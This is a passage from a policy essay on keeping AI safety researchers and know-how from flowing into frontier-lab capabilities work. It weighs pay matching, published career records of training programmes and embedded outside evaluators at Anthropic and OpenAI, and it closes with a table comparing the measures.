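Matching the labs' pay would be much more expensive. By Kidd's figures, paying a FAR.AI research scientist as much as a junior lab engineer would cost an extra $180,000 to $250,000 a year, or $18 million to $25 million for 100 researchers. If that kept five of them out of capabilities work, it would cost $3.6 million to $5 million per person to prevent about six minutes of acceleration.

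Higher pay is therefore a poor way to reduce leakage by average researchers, though it might still be worthwhile because it helps charities hire better people. It could also attract applicants who care mostly about money. Even Anthropic may have this problem, since a source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new staff joining for the pay and not the mission. Extra money may be best spent on keeping a few exceptional people, but those are the people labs can offer tens of millions of dollars.

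### Publishing career records

Publishing where trainees work would help donors and applicants choose between programmes, though it doesn't reduce leakage directly. MATS comes closest to publishing this, but its 2025 survey included no separate figure for capabilities work. Clay's dataset covers more programmes, but he had to rely on LinkedIn profiles.

A useful record would show where each group's members worked, and on what type of team, after one, three and five years, and how many people the programme couldn't trace. It should separate a lab's safety, pretraining, product and policy teams. Small programmes would have to combine several cohorts so that readers couldn't identify individuals.

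Looking up MATS's 500 or so alumni would take one person only about three months if each took an hour. Programmes might avoid doing this because the results could embarrass them, so a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could make it a condition of a grant. Programmes might then describe doubtful jobs as safety work, but an outside researcher using fixed definitions could prevent most of that.

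### Outside evaluators with inside access

The main argument for safety researchers working at a lab is that they need access to its models and people. If an outside organisation can get that access, some researchers can do the work without joining the lab, where a manager could transfer them to pretraining.

Anthropic tried this in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

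In November, in its first assessment after that announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable precaution against leakage, but the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the best evidence for it.

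OpenAI announced a similar scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if the finding concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

These arrangements are too new to judge by their results, and six people can't replace a lab's safety teams. Evaluators can find a problem, but the lab's own engineers usually have to fix it. The arrangements could also give know-how a new way to spread between labs. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company, or a third lab, would very much want to hire someone who had seen both companies' methods. METR is based in California, so it couldn't use a non-compete to stop that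 person from taking the job.

Assigning different evaluators to each lab and keeping them away from training methods they don't need to see could reduce the risk. Even with that risk, embedded evaluators look like one of the more promising options, because they give safety researchers a reason to stay outside the labs and give the public some information that doesn't come from the companies.

### The measures compared

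The evidence in this table is about whether each measure reduces leakage, not whether it is worthwhile for other reasons.

| Measure | Channel | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competes and garden leave | Knowledge transfer, and labour supply during the wait | Moderate in other industries, weak for frontier labs | Can keep safety staff out of independent jobs |
| Trade-secret lawsuits | Knowledge transfer | Weak, especially for tacit knowledge | May make staff afraid to speak |
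| Limits on internal access | Knowledge transfer | Plausible but untested | Slows some safety research |
| Delayed publication | Capabilities externality | Weak | Can hide flaws and put off recruits |
| Selecting for commitment | Labour supply | Weak | Turns away some able people |
| Steering trainees to other research or careers | Labour supply and capabilities externality | Weak for research topics, plausible for policy and journalism | Fewer people on some technical problems |
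| More independent jobs | Labour supply | Plausible, with a few supporting cases | Money and experienced managers |
| Matching lab pay | Labour supply | Weak | Millions of dollars a year for each move prevented |
| Publishing career records | None directly | Would improve estimates of leakage | Staff time and some loss of privacy |
| Embedded evaluators | Labour supply, with some risk of knowledge transfer | Too new to judge | Labs can redact findings, and OpenAI can ask for delays |
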